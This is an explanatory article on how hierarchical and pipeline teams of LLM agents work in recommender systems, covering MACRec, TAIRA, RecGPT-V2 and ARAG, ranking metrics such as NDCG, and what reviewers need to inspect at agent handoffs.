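# Hierarchical and pipeline teams of LLM agents in recommender systems: how they fail and how they can be overseen

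## What does a team of LLM agents do inside a recommender?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue to show to a particular person, such as films on a streaming service's home page or products in a shop's app. Engineers have mostly built these systems from statistical models that predict what a user will click, watch or buy. In the last few years, they have also begun to give parts of the job to large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, and in particular to LLM agents. An agent is a program in which an LLM picks the next step, other software carries it out, and the LLM receives the result before continuing. Some recommenders use several agents. In a hierarchy, a manager agent divides the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. In a pipeline, the agents run in a fixed order, each working from the previous agent's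 output.

In their survey *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) counted 27 to 30 papers on agent-based recommendation for 2024 and 90 to 93 for 2025. The share describing multi-agent systems rose from 22.2% in 2024 to 28.6% in early 2026. At least one such team, Alibaba's RecGPT, already serves shoppers on Taobao.

### The conventional recommender

A big service may hold millions of items, far too many for an accurate model to examine while a page loads. Recommenders therefore narrow the catalogue in stages. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Ahead of time, the system turns data about each item (description, attributes, images, past buyers) into a compact representation, such as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It models each user from a profile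 and from the user history, which records what the person has browsed, clicked and bought. Retrieval then compares user and items with a quick calculation, such as multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and keeps some hundreds of items, called the candidate set. A slower and more accurate model ranks the candidates and keeps about ten. A last re-ranking step may adjust those ten for variety, freshness, fairness or the company's commercial goals.

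The service displays the result, records the user's clicks and purchases, and adds them to the history. Engineers retrain the models on this data, for instance every day or every week. Users can click only on items they were shown, so the recommender's choices shape the data for its next round of training.

The arrangement is fast and cheap to run for the everyday task of choosing ten items to show a user. It works less well for a request such as planning a week's holiday on a budget, where the parts have to fit together and the traveller keeps changing the requirements. Requests like this are the main argument for using agents.

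### What makes a program an agent

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, define an LLM agent as a bundle of five things, $A = (\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{F}, \Omega)$: a language model $\mathcal{M}$, the inputs $\mathcal{I}$ it can observe, the outputs $\mathcal{O}$ it can produce, the tools $\mathcal{F}$ it can call (a catalogue search, a stock check) and a memory $\Omega$. At step $t$ the agent takes an input $i_t$, fetches the relevant piece of memory $\omega$, and produces

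$$o_t = f_{\mathcal{M},\mathcal{F}}(i_t, \omega).$$

In a recommender, an agent's input includes the user's identity, the conversation, the purchase history, the current candidate set and any applicable business, safety or privacy rules. Its output is an action: retrieve, rank, recommend, ask the user something, or explain. When an agent "decides" to search the catalogue, the model's output names the search and ordinary software runs it.

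On their account, this becomes full autonomy when the agent works in a loop: it observes, plans, acts, checks the outcome, and then chooses its next action or stops. An LLM that answers the prompt "recommend five movies for this user" has no such loop, and neither does a program that always fetches product descriptions and then writes an explanation from them. But Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo treat "agentic" as a matter of degree, and they separate structure from control. A system can split a goal among specialised roles, call tools and keep a memory even if its designers fixed every step in advance. Much of what researchers call an agent is limited in this way. In Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's own experiments, a "profiler" is a single model call that summarises a shopper's history, and a "ranker" is another call that reads the summary and orders the items.

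Agents are now used at nearly every stage of the conventional sequence. Lin and colleagues survey systems in which agents turn a user's sentence into search constraints, fetch evidence from reviews or past purchases, filter and reorder candidates, write explanations, and enforce safety rules. Designers often leave scoring the whole catalogue to older models. AgentDR, one of the surveyed systems, has several conventional recommenders rank the full catalogue, then uses the agent to merge their lists and reason about which products replace or complement each other. Lin and colleagues suggest that tool-using agents often succeed because the LLM coordinates components that rank better than it does.

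Agents also help test and develop recommenders. Some simulate users, so that developers can test a recommender without involving real ones. Others do engineering work. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes agents that propose new settings for a recommender and schedule live A/B tests, in which some users get the new settings and others keep the old. A person has to review each test before it starts. *RecSys Factory* (2026) reports on engineering agents in three business lines over 78 days. Engineering agents change the recommender for everybody, and their mistakes look like ordinary bad software releases. Mistakes by agents that choose items for one person in one session are harder to spot and depend much more on how the team divides its work.

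### One birthday party, two designs

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo illustrate the division of work with a running example. A parent asks a shopping assistant for "a Mickey Mouse-themed birthday party". The assistant asks about colours and dietary restrictions, and the parent answers "Gluten free". The assistant proposes a first set of items, and the parent then wants balloons and a larger cake.

A ranked list of similar products would not meet this request, because the cake, decorations and party favours have to look as if they belong together. The system must also remember a requirement that the parent stated halfway through the conversation, which applies to the food but not the balloons. In a variant of the example, the parent mentions two guests who need a gluten-free diet, and the memory stores the remark as a short record, "guest_allergy: gluten". When an agent later prepares to look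 for cakes, the system retrieves that record and adds it to the search.

In a hierarchy, a manager agent reads the conversation and works out what the parent needs for the party. It starts separate workers for cakes, decorations and favours, and gives each an assignment, such as finding gluten-free Mickey Mouse cakes within the budget. The workers search the catalogue separately and report back, and the manager assembles the bundle. If the parent then asks for balloons, the manager can send out the decorations worker again without repeating the cake search. The manager can also ask about allergies before any search begins, if nobody has done so. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues, 2026) adds that workers in a hierarchy may also compete, each proposing a recommendation for the coordinator to choose from. Whether the workers cooperate or compete, the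 cake worker learns from its assignment that the cake must be gluten free, unless it can read the conversation or the memory itself.

In a pipeline, the system plans the same party in an order that the designers fixed beforehand. It retrieves cakes, then decorations, then favours. A checking agent then checks the collected items against the theme and dietary needs, and a ranking agent ranks them. Each agent passes the next one a handoff, which is a message or list, along with the gluten-free requirement. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, who also describe this version, point out that it still has specialised roles, tools and a memory. It cannot change the order of the steps, ask the parent a question that the designers did not foresee, or stop early. Ranganathan and colleagues compare this pattern to the way separate engineering teams in industry each run one stage of a recommender and write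 the results to a database for the next.

Many real systems mix the two. In Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's full architecture for the party, a coordinating agent starts cake, decoration and favour workers on demand, as in a hierarchy, and everything they find then goes through a consistency checker and a ranker, as in a pipeline. The literature therefore uses the labels loosely. Ranganathan and colleagues class MACRec, a well-known research system, as a pipeline, although its manager assigns sub-tasks to other agents and merges their answers, and they describe its roles as hierarchical a page or two earlier. Having a manager also doesn't determine how much freedom a system has. A manager may follow a rigid script, and a single stage of a pipeline may contain an agent that repeats its searches as it sees fit. With an unfamiliar system, it is safer to ignore the label and ask which component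 decides what runs next and what information each agent receives.

### How researchers score a list

Most experiments on these teams report one of two scores, hit rate or NDCG@10, and both require a known right answer. Researchers usually get that answer by hiding something the user did. Suppose a shopper bought a balloon set. The researchers remove that purchase from the shopper's history, mix the balloon set with nine other products, and ask the recommender to rank all ten. It ranks a tablecloth first, a chocolate cake second, and the balloon set third.

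Hit rate at $k$ is the share of test cases in which the hidden item is among the first $k$. Here the hidden item, the balloon, is third, so the list counts as a hit at 3 and a miss at 2. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for the item's rank. It adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ for each correct item at position $r$, then divides the total by the highest total any ordering could give. With one correct item, the highest total is 1, so the balloon in third place gives an NDCG of $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$.

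| Position of the hidden purchase | Hit at 3 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.000 |
| 2 | yes | 0.631 |
| 3 | yes | 0.500 |
| 4 | no | 0.431 |
| 10 | no | 0.289 |

If the shopper had bought two of the ten items, and these were ranked second and fifth, the list would score 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. The highest possible score is 1.631, so the NDCG would be 0.62.

Ranking scores mean little unless we know how the test was set up. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo test their agent teams on one hidden purchase and nine products drawn at random from the same category. Ordering the ten items at random gives an average NDCG@10 of 0.4544, so a team that averages 0.5 on this test has learned very little about its shoppers. The same score would be remarkable for a system that had to find the item among a million. Hit rate at 10 is useless here because every ordering of ten candidates scores a perfect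 1.

A further gap matters more for oversight. The formula gives credit for the right item but takes nothing off for a harmful one. Suppose the shopper is the parent who asked for gluten-free food, and the chocolate cake in second place contains wheat. The list scores 0.5, the same as it would with a gluten-free cake in that place.

### What a reviewer would want to know

A reviewer, meaning a person or a program that inspects the agents' decisions and may block or change them, needs to see more than the final list. For the party, the reviewer needs to know whether the words "gluten free" reached the cake search. The reviewer also needs to check grounding, which means checking claims against outside evidence, to find out whether the claim that this cake contains no gluten came from the catalogue entry or was an agent's guess from the product's name. A reviewer may also want to know which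 suitable cakes the ranker rejected, and whether a preference left over from last year's party affected that choice. Replacing the cake helps one parent once. Correcting the stored record of the allergy also helps that parent next time, and rewriting a manager's instructions changes what every user gets.

Lin and colleagues note that a system can rank relevant items while relying on unsupported evidence or exposing sensitive details of a user's profile. They add that a high NDCG or hit rate does not show that an agent picked the right tool or checked its claims against the catalogue. They find that most papers still rely mainly on ranking scores, and they want evaluators to record and measure the whole sequence of inputs, internal states, actions, tool results and outputs.

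Even with a full record, a reviewer may struggle to tell whether a recommendation was wrong. The catalogue might contain thirty cakes that this parent would like, but the log shows at most the one that somebody bought. In the ten-item test, the other nine products count as failures only because the shopper did not buy them. The shopper may never have seen them, so a good list can get a low score.

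Live behaviour gives more evidence, but it is doubtful evidence. A click shows only that something caught the user's eye. If the parent clicks on a cake, reads the ingredients and closes the page, a system that counts clicks records a success. Exposure also distorts the record, because popular items are shown more, collect more clicks, and are then shown even more. Ranganathan and colleagues object that recommenders built to maximise a single quantity, such as click-through rate or watch time, neglect diversity, fairness and explainability. They also doubt that offline scores such as NDCG capture what users gain from a conversational, context-aware recommender. Neither point establishes how far a reviewer should discount a given click, and that probably varies a good deal between a video feed and a cake shop.

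The gluten-free requirement is unusually easy to check because the parent stated it outright and an accurate ingredient list shows whether a cake meets it. A reviewer who finds wheat can call the recommendation an error without knowing the family's taste. There is no such test for the tablecloth at the top of the list.

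## How does a manager-led recommender work?

MACRec, TAIRA and RecGPT-V2 each put one LLM agent in charge of several others, but they differ in how freely that agent can change course. MACRec's manager chooses its next step after every reply from a worker. TAIRA's manager writes a plan first and may revise it between phases. In RecGPT-V2, the Taobao system, a planner reads the shopper's history, assigns the work and takes no further part.

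### MACRec: one call at a time

*MACRec* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework built around a Manager that repeats three steps. In the Thought step, the Manager writes out where the task stands, such as whether it needs to know more about the user. In the Action step, it either calls another agent or gives an answer, which ends the run. In the Observation step, it receives the called agent's reply, and the loop starts again.

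Suppose the task is to rank a list of films by how likely a person is to watch each one next. The Manager calls a User Analyst, which has one tool for looking up the person's profile in a database and another for retrieving their past interactions. The second tool returns only interactions from before the current time, so the User Analyst can't see what the person watched next. The User Analyst sends back a written analysis. An Item Analyst can do the same for a film, but Wang and colleagues concede that it can hardly examine every film in the history and the candidate set. The Manager may therefore have to rank films that no worker has analysed.

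Developers choose the workers to suit the task. To predict a rating, they use both analysts. For a conversation, they add a Task Interpreter, which turns the dialogue into a clear instruction for the Manager, and a Searcher, which searches a source such as Wikipedia and summarises the results. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user likes "Schindler's List" and wants similar historical films. The Task Interpreter restates the request. The Manager then calls the Searcher twice, once for films about history and once for films like "Schindler's List", and recommends "Amistad".

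The Manager in this example works from the Task Interpreter's version of the conversation. When a conversation is long, the Task Interpreter reads only the last part, and it can call a summarising tool to shorten that further. If a parent says "gluten free" early in a long chat, those words might never reach the Manager.

The Reflector runs only when the Manager is about to attempt the same task again. It first checks the previous answer, and if it finds nothing to improve, the system stops there. Otherwise it writes a critique for the next attempt. In one example, the Manager leaves an item out of its ranking, the Reflector points to the required format, and the Manager includes the item in its second answer. A critique can also concern substance, such as a failure to consider the few films the user rated highly.

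Wang and colleagues describe tools for the analysts, the Searcher, and the Task Interpreter, but none for the Reflector, which presumably sees only the text of the run. That text is enough to spot a missing item, but a poor basis for noticing that an analyst misread the user's history. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *MADRec* that such review usually comes after most of the reasoning is over. The original paper can't settle the matter because it is a demonstration, with open code and a web page that displays the agents' exchanges, and reports no accuracy results.

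### TAIRA: a plan with names in it

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent*, attribute LLM agents' trouble with vague or multi-part requests to poor planning. In their system, TAIRA, the manager writes a plan before any worker starts.

The plan is in JSON, a text format that ordinary software can read. It restates the user's request and the main task, then lists the sub-tasks. Each sub-task has a "content" field, which describes the work, and an "agent" field, which names the worker. The last sub-task must go either to the Interactor, which writes the reply to the user, or to the Planner, which is the manager's own re-planning function under a separate name. If it goes to the Planner, the manager writes a new plan using what the workers have found so far. In symbols,

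$$P_{i+1} = H(P_i, I_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the current plan, $I_i$ is the information gathered up to that point and $H$ is the planning step. The cycle ends when a plan finishes with the Interactor.

The manager also uses a library of "thought patterns", which are general lessons from earlier requests. Each pattern describes a type of task, gives advice on solving it, and sets out a template of steps. For a new request, the manager retrieves a few similar patterns (for example, five) and picks the closest. If none fits well, it takes only the general advice from a related one. Some patterns come from the agents' own successes, and others from human experts, who either write advice directly or correct a failed run.

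In one of Yu and colleagues' examples of such a correction, a shopper asks for blouses for a gathering with friends and adds, "I'm not sure about the specific wearing scene." An expert reviewing a failed run for this kind of request noted that the recommender had ignored the second sentence. Under the resulting pattern, the manager should find out what occasions the user might have in mind and prepare a separate list for each.

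With that pattern, the manager first plans only a search for types of gathering. The Searcher reports casual and semi-formal gatherings, and suitable features for casual blouses. The manager then writes a second plan, in which the Searcher looks up features for semi-formal blouses, the Item Retriever finds products for each occasion, and the Interactor presents two lists. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran Reflexion, in which an agent criticises its own failed attempt and tries again. It offered casual blouses, concluded after the rejection that its search had been too vague, and then offered more unusual casual blouses.

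Before each sub-task, a Task Interpreter writes the worker's input from the task history, the manager's description and the previous worker's output. The Searcher must answer in at most twenty words. The Item Retriever shortens its request to at most fifteen words, with the product type first and finer preferences after it, and searches the catalogue with that phrase. When a shopper has many requirements, these limits will probably cut some of them, even if the manager's plan was complete.

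The written instructions also partly conflict. The pattern for unclear occasions calls for about three scenarios, while the standing description of the Planner limits it to two product types. The blouse plan has two scenarios, perhaps because of that limit, though this may be a coincidence. A person can see the conflict because both instructions are in plain English.

Yu and colleagues tested TAIRA on generated shopping requests. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and an LLM played the shopper and graded the lists. A run succeeded if the simulated shopper found enough suitable items and no sub-task exceeded its retry limit. TAIRA succeeded on 88.2% of clothing requests, compared with 67.2% for MACRec. The figures were 75.7% and 63.5% for beauty products, and 74.8% and 63.4% for music. The gap in ranking quality was smaller. For clothing, TAIRA's NDCG@10 was 0.731 and MACRec's was 0.685, a difference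 that was not statistically significant.

The researchers generated their test requests from seven types of scenario, including product bundles, matching items and unclear occasions. This suited TAIRA well, because its published thought patterns describe several of the same types. To check how much this mattered, the researchers removed the pattern for one type of request at each level of difficulty. Success on the hard clothing requests fell from 85.7% to 78.3%, still above Reflexion's 72.1%. Removing patterns altogether cut success on clothing requests from 88.2% to 79.4%, while removing the phased re-planning cut it only to 84.8%. Most of the measurable benefit seems to come from reusing thought patterns, and less from the manager's re-planning.

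### RecGPT-V2: planner, experts and arbiter

RecGPT-V2 fills the "Guess What You Like" area of Taobao's home page, where it has to guess what shoppers might want because they haven't asked for anything. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's RecGPT team, presents the design as a fix for the previous version, which ran several LLM "routes" in parallel. Each route processed the user's whole history, on average 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and suggested candidates without access to the other routes' suggestions. The duplication rate between routes reached 13.46%.

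The new version has three levels. At the top, a Global Planner receives the context $C = \{\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{E}\}$. Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the user's past behaviour, with each click, search or purchase and its time, $\mathcal{U}$ is a profile of fixed attributes and current interests, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment: weather, season and trending events. From this the planner writes $K$ "personas", each covering one side of what the user may want:

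$$\{p_1, p_2, \dots, p_K\} = f_{\text{planner}}(C).$$

Each persona goes to an expert agent, which predicts a set of item tags, meaning short product descriptions such as "Wool Blend Cardigan":

$$\mathcal{T}_k = f_{\text{expert}}(p_k).$$

A Decision Arbiter then pools the tags and selects the best $N$ of them as a group, so that it can avoid near-duplicates:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{final}} = f_{\text{arbiter}}(\mathcal{T}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{T}_K,\; C).$$

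The formulas for the planner and the arbiter include the context $C$, but the expert's formula does not. Each expert works from its persona alone, so the design avoids processing the same history many times. (*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version, which also gives the experts the user's recent clicks.) The arbiter, which has the full context, checks whether each tag is relevant to the user's interests, fits the profile and history, is specific, and describes a product that exists. It can drop a bad tag, but it can't add a good one that every expert missed because it selects only from the pool.

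The RecGPT team illustrates this with a 35-year-old woman in Tianjin, as the weather cools and the Mid-Autumn Festival and Halloween approach. The planner writes three expert personas, for women's fashion, children's products and health. The fashion expert suggests a wool cardigan, the children's expert suggests a moisturising lotion and a Halloween costume, and the health expert suggests adjustable dumbbells, which fit the woman's earlier interest in fitness. The final selection includes all of these except the costume, and the published example doesn't explain why it was dropped.

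A conventional model, rather than any of the agents, searches the catalogue for products that match the selected tags. A further calculation, which weighs expected clicks against expected sales, determines how many of these products to show alongside those from Taobao's existing recommender.

The experts needed a good deal of training for their narrow job. The team first trained them on examples pairing a persona with the product categories that the user turned to next, then refined them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and receives a score for each. The score is

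$$R = R_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{align}} \ge \tau_{\text{align}}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{div}} \ge \tau_{\text{div}}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{len}} \ge \tau_{\text{len}}].$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ measures how many of the user's later categories the tags cover. Each bracketed term equals 1 if the tags meet a minimum standard for quality (scored by a model derived from the system's automated judge), variety or length, and 0 if they don't. Failing any one standard makes the whole score zero. On a test of whether the top 30 tags matched the categories of the user's later activity, the fully trained experts scored 32.60%, against 26.29% for the previous system. The same base model without this training scored 23.08%, so dividing the work among experts gave no advantage without the training.

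The RecGPT team also reports that exclusive recall rose from 9.39% to 10.99%. It doesn't define the measure, which presumably counts relevant items that no other part of the recommender found. The rise is consistent with less overlap, but the team gives no duplication rate for the new system to compare with the old system's 13.46%, so its claim that the hierarchy eliminates the duplication hasn't been publicly tested.

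The online test ran for two weeks, with 1% of Taobao's traffic on the new system and 1% on the old. The abstract, introduction and conclusion of *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* give slightly different results. The figures below come from its results table, which matches the introduction.

| Change from RecGPT-V1 | Product grid | Mixed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to product pages | +3.64% | +1.29% |
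| Click-through rate | +3.01% | +1.50% |
| Value of completed purchases | +2.11% | +0.34% |
| Share of items new to the user | +11.46% | +4.49% |
| Users retained after 30 days | not applicable | +0.05% |

The abstract puts the first three product-grid figures at 3.71%, 2.98% and 2.19%. Differences of that size hardly matter. The two versions also differ in many ways besides the hierarchy, which matters more. The RecGPT team compressed the user histories, retrained the models, rewrote the explanations under each product and changed how the system matches tags to products. Real shoppers responded well to the combined changes, but we can't tell from the test how much of that response was due to having a planner.

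### A supervisor that can ask questions

*Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation* (De Castro, Silva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating what a manager contributes. The researchers used the same search engine throughout and changed only what sat between it and the user. Their data came from the 1,000 most active users in a set of Amazon electronics reviews.

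An LLM played a shopper who knew the category, features and price of a hidden target product but could not name it. The engine retrieved ten items and showed the top three. The shopper accepted an item if its category and features matched and its price was within 30% of the target's. The baseline system answered one query with one list. A second version had a supervisor agent that could ask for clarification, and a third also stored the shopper's preferences in memory.

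| | Target among ten retrieved | Shopper accepted an item | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | 50.7% | 37.6% | 1.00 |
| Supervisor | 51.1% | 57.9% | 2.09 |
| Supervisor with memory | 51.6% | 66.5% | 3.68 |

With the supervisor, acceptance rose by 28.9 percentage points, while the hit rate, which measures how often the system finds the hidden product, barely changed. The supervisor led more shoppers to an acceptable substitute, which de Castro and colleagues credit to a re-ranking step that uses the conversation. The hit rate alone would not show this improvement.

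The baseline was weak, though, because it had only one attempt. The supervisor usually showed its first list on the opening turn (on average at turn 1.16, or 1.02 with memory), so most of the clarifying must have happened after a first list had failed. Part of the gain may come from having more chances to show an acceptable product. Testing a version that offered three more products after each rejection, without asking questions, would have helped separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of clarifying.

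In another experiment in the same paper, 998 simulated users had up to six turns to describe a hidden product. By the sixth turn, the system had retrieved the target in 74.75% of sessions but had shown it in 62.63%. The user therefore never saw the right product in about one in six of the sessions where the system found it. The gap was wider after the first turn, when the system had retrieved the target in 46.39% of sessions and shown it in 28.36%.

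Memory helped on average when a user returned with a vague request. In a small test with 30 invented profiles, an LLM judge preferred the list made with memory in 57% of cases and the list made without it in 33%. De Castro and colleagues suggest that old preferences can interfere with recommendations once the user's wishes have changed.

The experiments test clarification and memory in a system with a supervisor, but they don't compare a hierarchy with a pipeline. The single-query baseline had no clarifying questions, memory or second attempts, and a pipeline could have all three. Its designers could put a fixed questioning stage before retrieval, store the answers, and run the sequence again after a rejection.

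### What only the manager decides

A hierarchy adds a manager agent that decides how to divide the task for each request, controls what the workers are told, and makes or arranges the final choice. The three systems distribute these powers differently. Clarifying questions, memory and review can all exist without a manager.

| System | Divides the task | What a worker receives | Makes the final choice |
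|---|---|---|---|
| MACRec | Manager, one call at a time | The Manager's request, plus any records its tools can fetch | Manager |
| TAIRA | Manager, in a written plan | An input that the Task Interpreter writes from the plan and results so far | Item Retriever ranks products; Interactor assembles the lists |
| RecGPT-V2 | Global Planner | One persona | Arbiter selects tags; conventional models select products |

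A bad division of the work is hard to spot from the workers' output. If the planner had written no persona for children's products in the Tianjin example, the fashion and health experts would still have produced sensible tags, and a reviewer checking each tag would have found nothing wrong. Ranganathan and colleagues list the coordinator as a potential single point of failure in this kind of system. TAIRA's written plan makes an omission easier to find, because a reader can compare its sub-tasks with the request.

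Every agent's prompt costs money, so it makes sense for a manager to send its workers as little text as possible. *HiMA-Ecom* (2025), a study from JD.com, Microsoft and two universities, reports token use for shopping assistants, which answer questions and call shop software as well as helping people find products. At every step, the system builds a new prompt for the active agent from its instructions, tool descriptions, recalled memories, the dialogue so far and earlier tool results. A query to the hierarchy used 9,338 tokens on average, while single agents built on other models averaged between 2,104 and 2,795. RecGPT-V2 saved computing power only in comparison with its predecessor, which was even more wasteful.

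The JD.com system also gives each agent its own memory, so a past request that the master agent can recall may be missing from a worker's prompt. In the birthday party example, the manager could have the allergy on record but leave it out of the cake worker's prompt. The worker might then return a chocolate cake without checking it for the allergen, and its own log would show that it had followed its assignment exactly.

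The final choice can still discard a good result, as when de Castro and colleagues' system retrieves the right product but does not display it. TAIRA leaves less room for this because its Interactor is instructed to include every list that the request calls for. MACRec's Manager has far more discretion. It may rank the candidates contrary to an analyst's advice, and Wang and colleagues set no rule for how much weight to give that advice.

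## How does a pipeline of recommendation agents work?

A pipeline usually runs five steps in order: summarise the user, retrieve candidates, check or enrich them, rank them, and explain the result. No agent in a pipeline has the discretion of MACRec's Manager.

For example, when a parent opens a toy shop's app, one agent reads their past purchases and writes a short description of what they seem to want. A search tool uses the description to retrieve a candidate set of, say, fifty toys. A checking agent drops the toys that don't fit and may add details to the others, such as a summary of their reviews. A ranking agent puts the remaining toys in order, and a final agent writes a line under each one explaining why it might suit the family.

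Published systems often depart from this order. *iAgent* (2025) describes a system that reorders a list from an existing recommender. First, an LLM parser determines what background knowledge the user's instruction requires and whether to look for it outside the model. Another LLM call then reorders the list, and a final step checks the result. The system in *AgenticRAG* (2025) processes the user's query, then runs retrieval, tool calls and reasoning in parallel before producing recommendations with explanations.

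The pipeline usually writes the explanation last, after it has chosen the products. RecGPT-V2 generates its explanations from the shopper's interests, the product's attributes and circumstances such as the weather. Such an explanation can be accurate without giving the reason the system recommended the product.

### What passes at a handoff

Agents pass each other several kinds of material, and ordinary software can check some kinds much more easily than others.

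| Form of handoff | Example | What ordinary software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Buys craft kits for a child of about six" | Little beyond the length |
| Structured fields | guest_allergy: gluten | Whether the field is there and holds an allowed value |
| List of items with scores | (cake 12, 0.91), (cake 7, 0.84) | Whether every item exists, and whether any is missing or repeated |
| Vector | A row of numbers in place of a product title | The format, but not the meaning |

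A structured field can lose information too. When the party assistant in Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's example stores the parent's remark as "guest_allergy: gluten", it loses the number of guests and records a diet as an allergy. An agent that reads only this record can't tell whether one small gluten-free cake beside an ordinary one would be enough.

Scores are less exact than they look. If a checking agent gives a cake 0.9 and a ranking agent gives it 0.7, the two scores may not be on the same scale. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo also note that most LLMs are poor at estimating their own uncertainty, so a later agent has little reason to treat 0.9 as a probability.

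Long lists of candidate items may not fit in a prompt, so the system in *RecAI* (2024) manages their flow with a separate module called the Candidate Bus.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo write a team's rules for communication as $\Pi = (C, \Gamma)$. $\Gamma$ is the set of message types that the agents may use, such as a "candidate_list" of items and scores, or a "compliance_report" that names items breaking a rule. $C$ is a grid of zeros and ones, with $C_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ may send messages to agent $j$. For four agents, a strict pipeline and a hierarchy managed by agent 1 look like this:

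$$C_{\text{pipeline}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{hierarchy}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the pipeline, agent 4 receives input only from agent 3. If only agent 1 has read the user's request, any information agent 4 has about it has passed through three handoffs. Designers can avoid this by giving every agent access to a shared memory, as in ARAG.

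### ARAG: four agents, not quite in a line

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and puts them in an LLM's prompt before the LLM answers. In a recommender, the documents are descriptions of items. *ARAG* (Yousefi Maragheh, Vadla and colleagues, 2025) added four LLM agents to this procedure.

ARAG first retrieves a set of candidates with an ordinary vector search. Two agents then work in parallel. The User Understanding Agent summarises the user's long-term preferences and current session, while the NLI Agent judges how well each candidate matches what the user seems to want. The NLI Agent is named after natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports another. After both finish, a Context Summary Agent condenses the NLI Agent's findings, and an Item Ranker Agent produces the final ranking.

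So ARAG's agents don't run strictly one after another, although the designers fixed the whole arrangement in advance. The parallel step saves time. A user waits for the slower of the two agents, not for both in turn:

$$T = t_{\text{retrieve}} + \max(t_{\text{user}},\, t_{\text{NLI}}) + t_{\text{summary}} + t_{\text{rank}}.$$

It also means that the NLI Agent can't consult the user summary, because the other agent is still writing it. Presumably the NLI Agent judges the items directly against the user's recorded behaviour. The system therefore forms two separate readings of the user, which could disagree. The summary might describe a shopper who now prefers formal clothes while the NLI Agent approves a batch of trainers, and the ranker would have to reconcile the two.

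The early retrieval matters more because the search finishes before any agent has read the user's history. What the User Understanding Agent learns therefore can't change which items are available. If the search returned no formal shoes, the ranker can't recommend any.

The agents communicate through a "blackboard", a shared memory where each one posts messages and reads the others'. Each message is a small JSON record with an identifier, the role of the agent that wrote it, the content, a score and a timestamp. Later agents can therefore read an early message itself rather than a summary of it. A reviewer can also use the roles and timestamps to see who wrote what and when.

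Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues tested ARAG on three datasets against standard RAG and a method based on the user's most recent activity. ARAG improved NDCG@5, which scores only the first five places, by up to 42.1%, and hit rate at 5 by up to 35.5%. These gains are large, but the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model in 2025, and the gains might be smaller with a stronger one. Neither competing method had ARAG's agents, so the results are evidence for adding them, but not for running them in this order rather than another.

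### The smallest pipeline: a profiler and a ranker

The simplest useful pipeline is a profiler followed by a ranker, two LLM calls in all. With $H$ for the user's history, $p$ for the profile, $S$ for the candidate set and $L$ for the final list:

$$p = f_{\text{profile}}(H), \qquad L = f_{\text{rank}}(p, S).$$

Suppose a shopper has bought a wooden train set, a bridge for it, a dinosaur jigsaw, watercolours, washable markers, a picture atlas and spare batteries for a toy drone. The profiler might write: "Buys for a child of about six. Likes wooden trains and art supplies. Prefers toys without screens." The ranker receives this profile and ten products, among them a wooden level crossing, finger paints, a talking robot and a set of drone propellers. It returns the products in ranked order, with the level crossing first, the finger paints second and the propellers ninth.

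The profile is fair, and most people who compared it with the history would approve it, but it leaves out the drone. If the shopper next bought the propellers, a ranker given only the profile had little chance of predicting that purchase.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, who tested this pattern on Amazon purchases, describe the profiler as a form of memory that compresses a history into a statement of intent. Their token counts for two groups of toy shoppers suggest that the ranker also received the history itself. When a single LLM call read the history and ranked the products, its input was 162 tokens shorter per shopper for one group than for the other. The combined input of the profiler and ranker differed by 326 tokens, about twice as much, as one would expect if both prompts included the history. If so, the profile directs the ranker's attention, but the drone batteries are still in the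 ranker's prompt.

Designers who want to save money or limit access to personal data may prefer to send only the profile. The pipeline diagram would look the same either way, so a reviewer has to read the ranker's prompt to find out which version is running.

### Why designers fix the order

A pipeline with a profiler and a ranker makes two LLM calls per recommendation list, so the operator can budget for two million calls to produce a million lists. In MACRec, the number of calls can vary by user, because the Manager may call an analyst once for one user and several times for the next.

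In many services, response time is a tighter constraint than cost. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo say that a real-time recommendation must often be made within tens of milliseconds, and every extra agent in a sequence adds to the wait. *Personalized Recommendation Tool Learning via Autonomous Language Agents* (2026) acknowledges that LLM agents are generally slower than conventional models, and describes them as practical for ranking offline or for reordering a list that a faster model has already produced. Both uses fit easily into a fixed sequence. In that paper's system, conventional models rank the entire catalogue for every user before the LLM is used.

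A fixed order also makes the stages easier to test separately. If the ranker always receives a profile and ten products, engineers can save a thousand such inputs, change the ranker's instructions, and rerun it without involving the profiler. The profiler is harder to change safely. If a new profiler writes longer profiles, the ranker's inputs will differ from the saved ones, and the old test results will no longer show how the ranker will behave.

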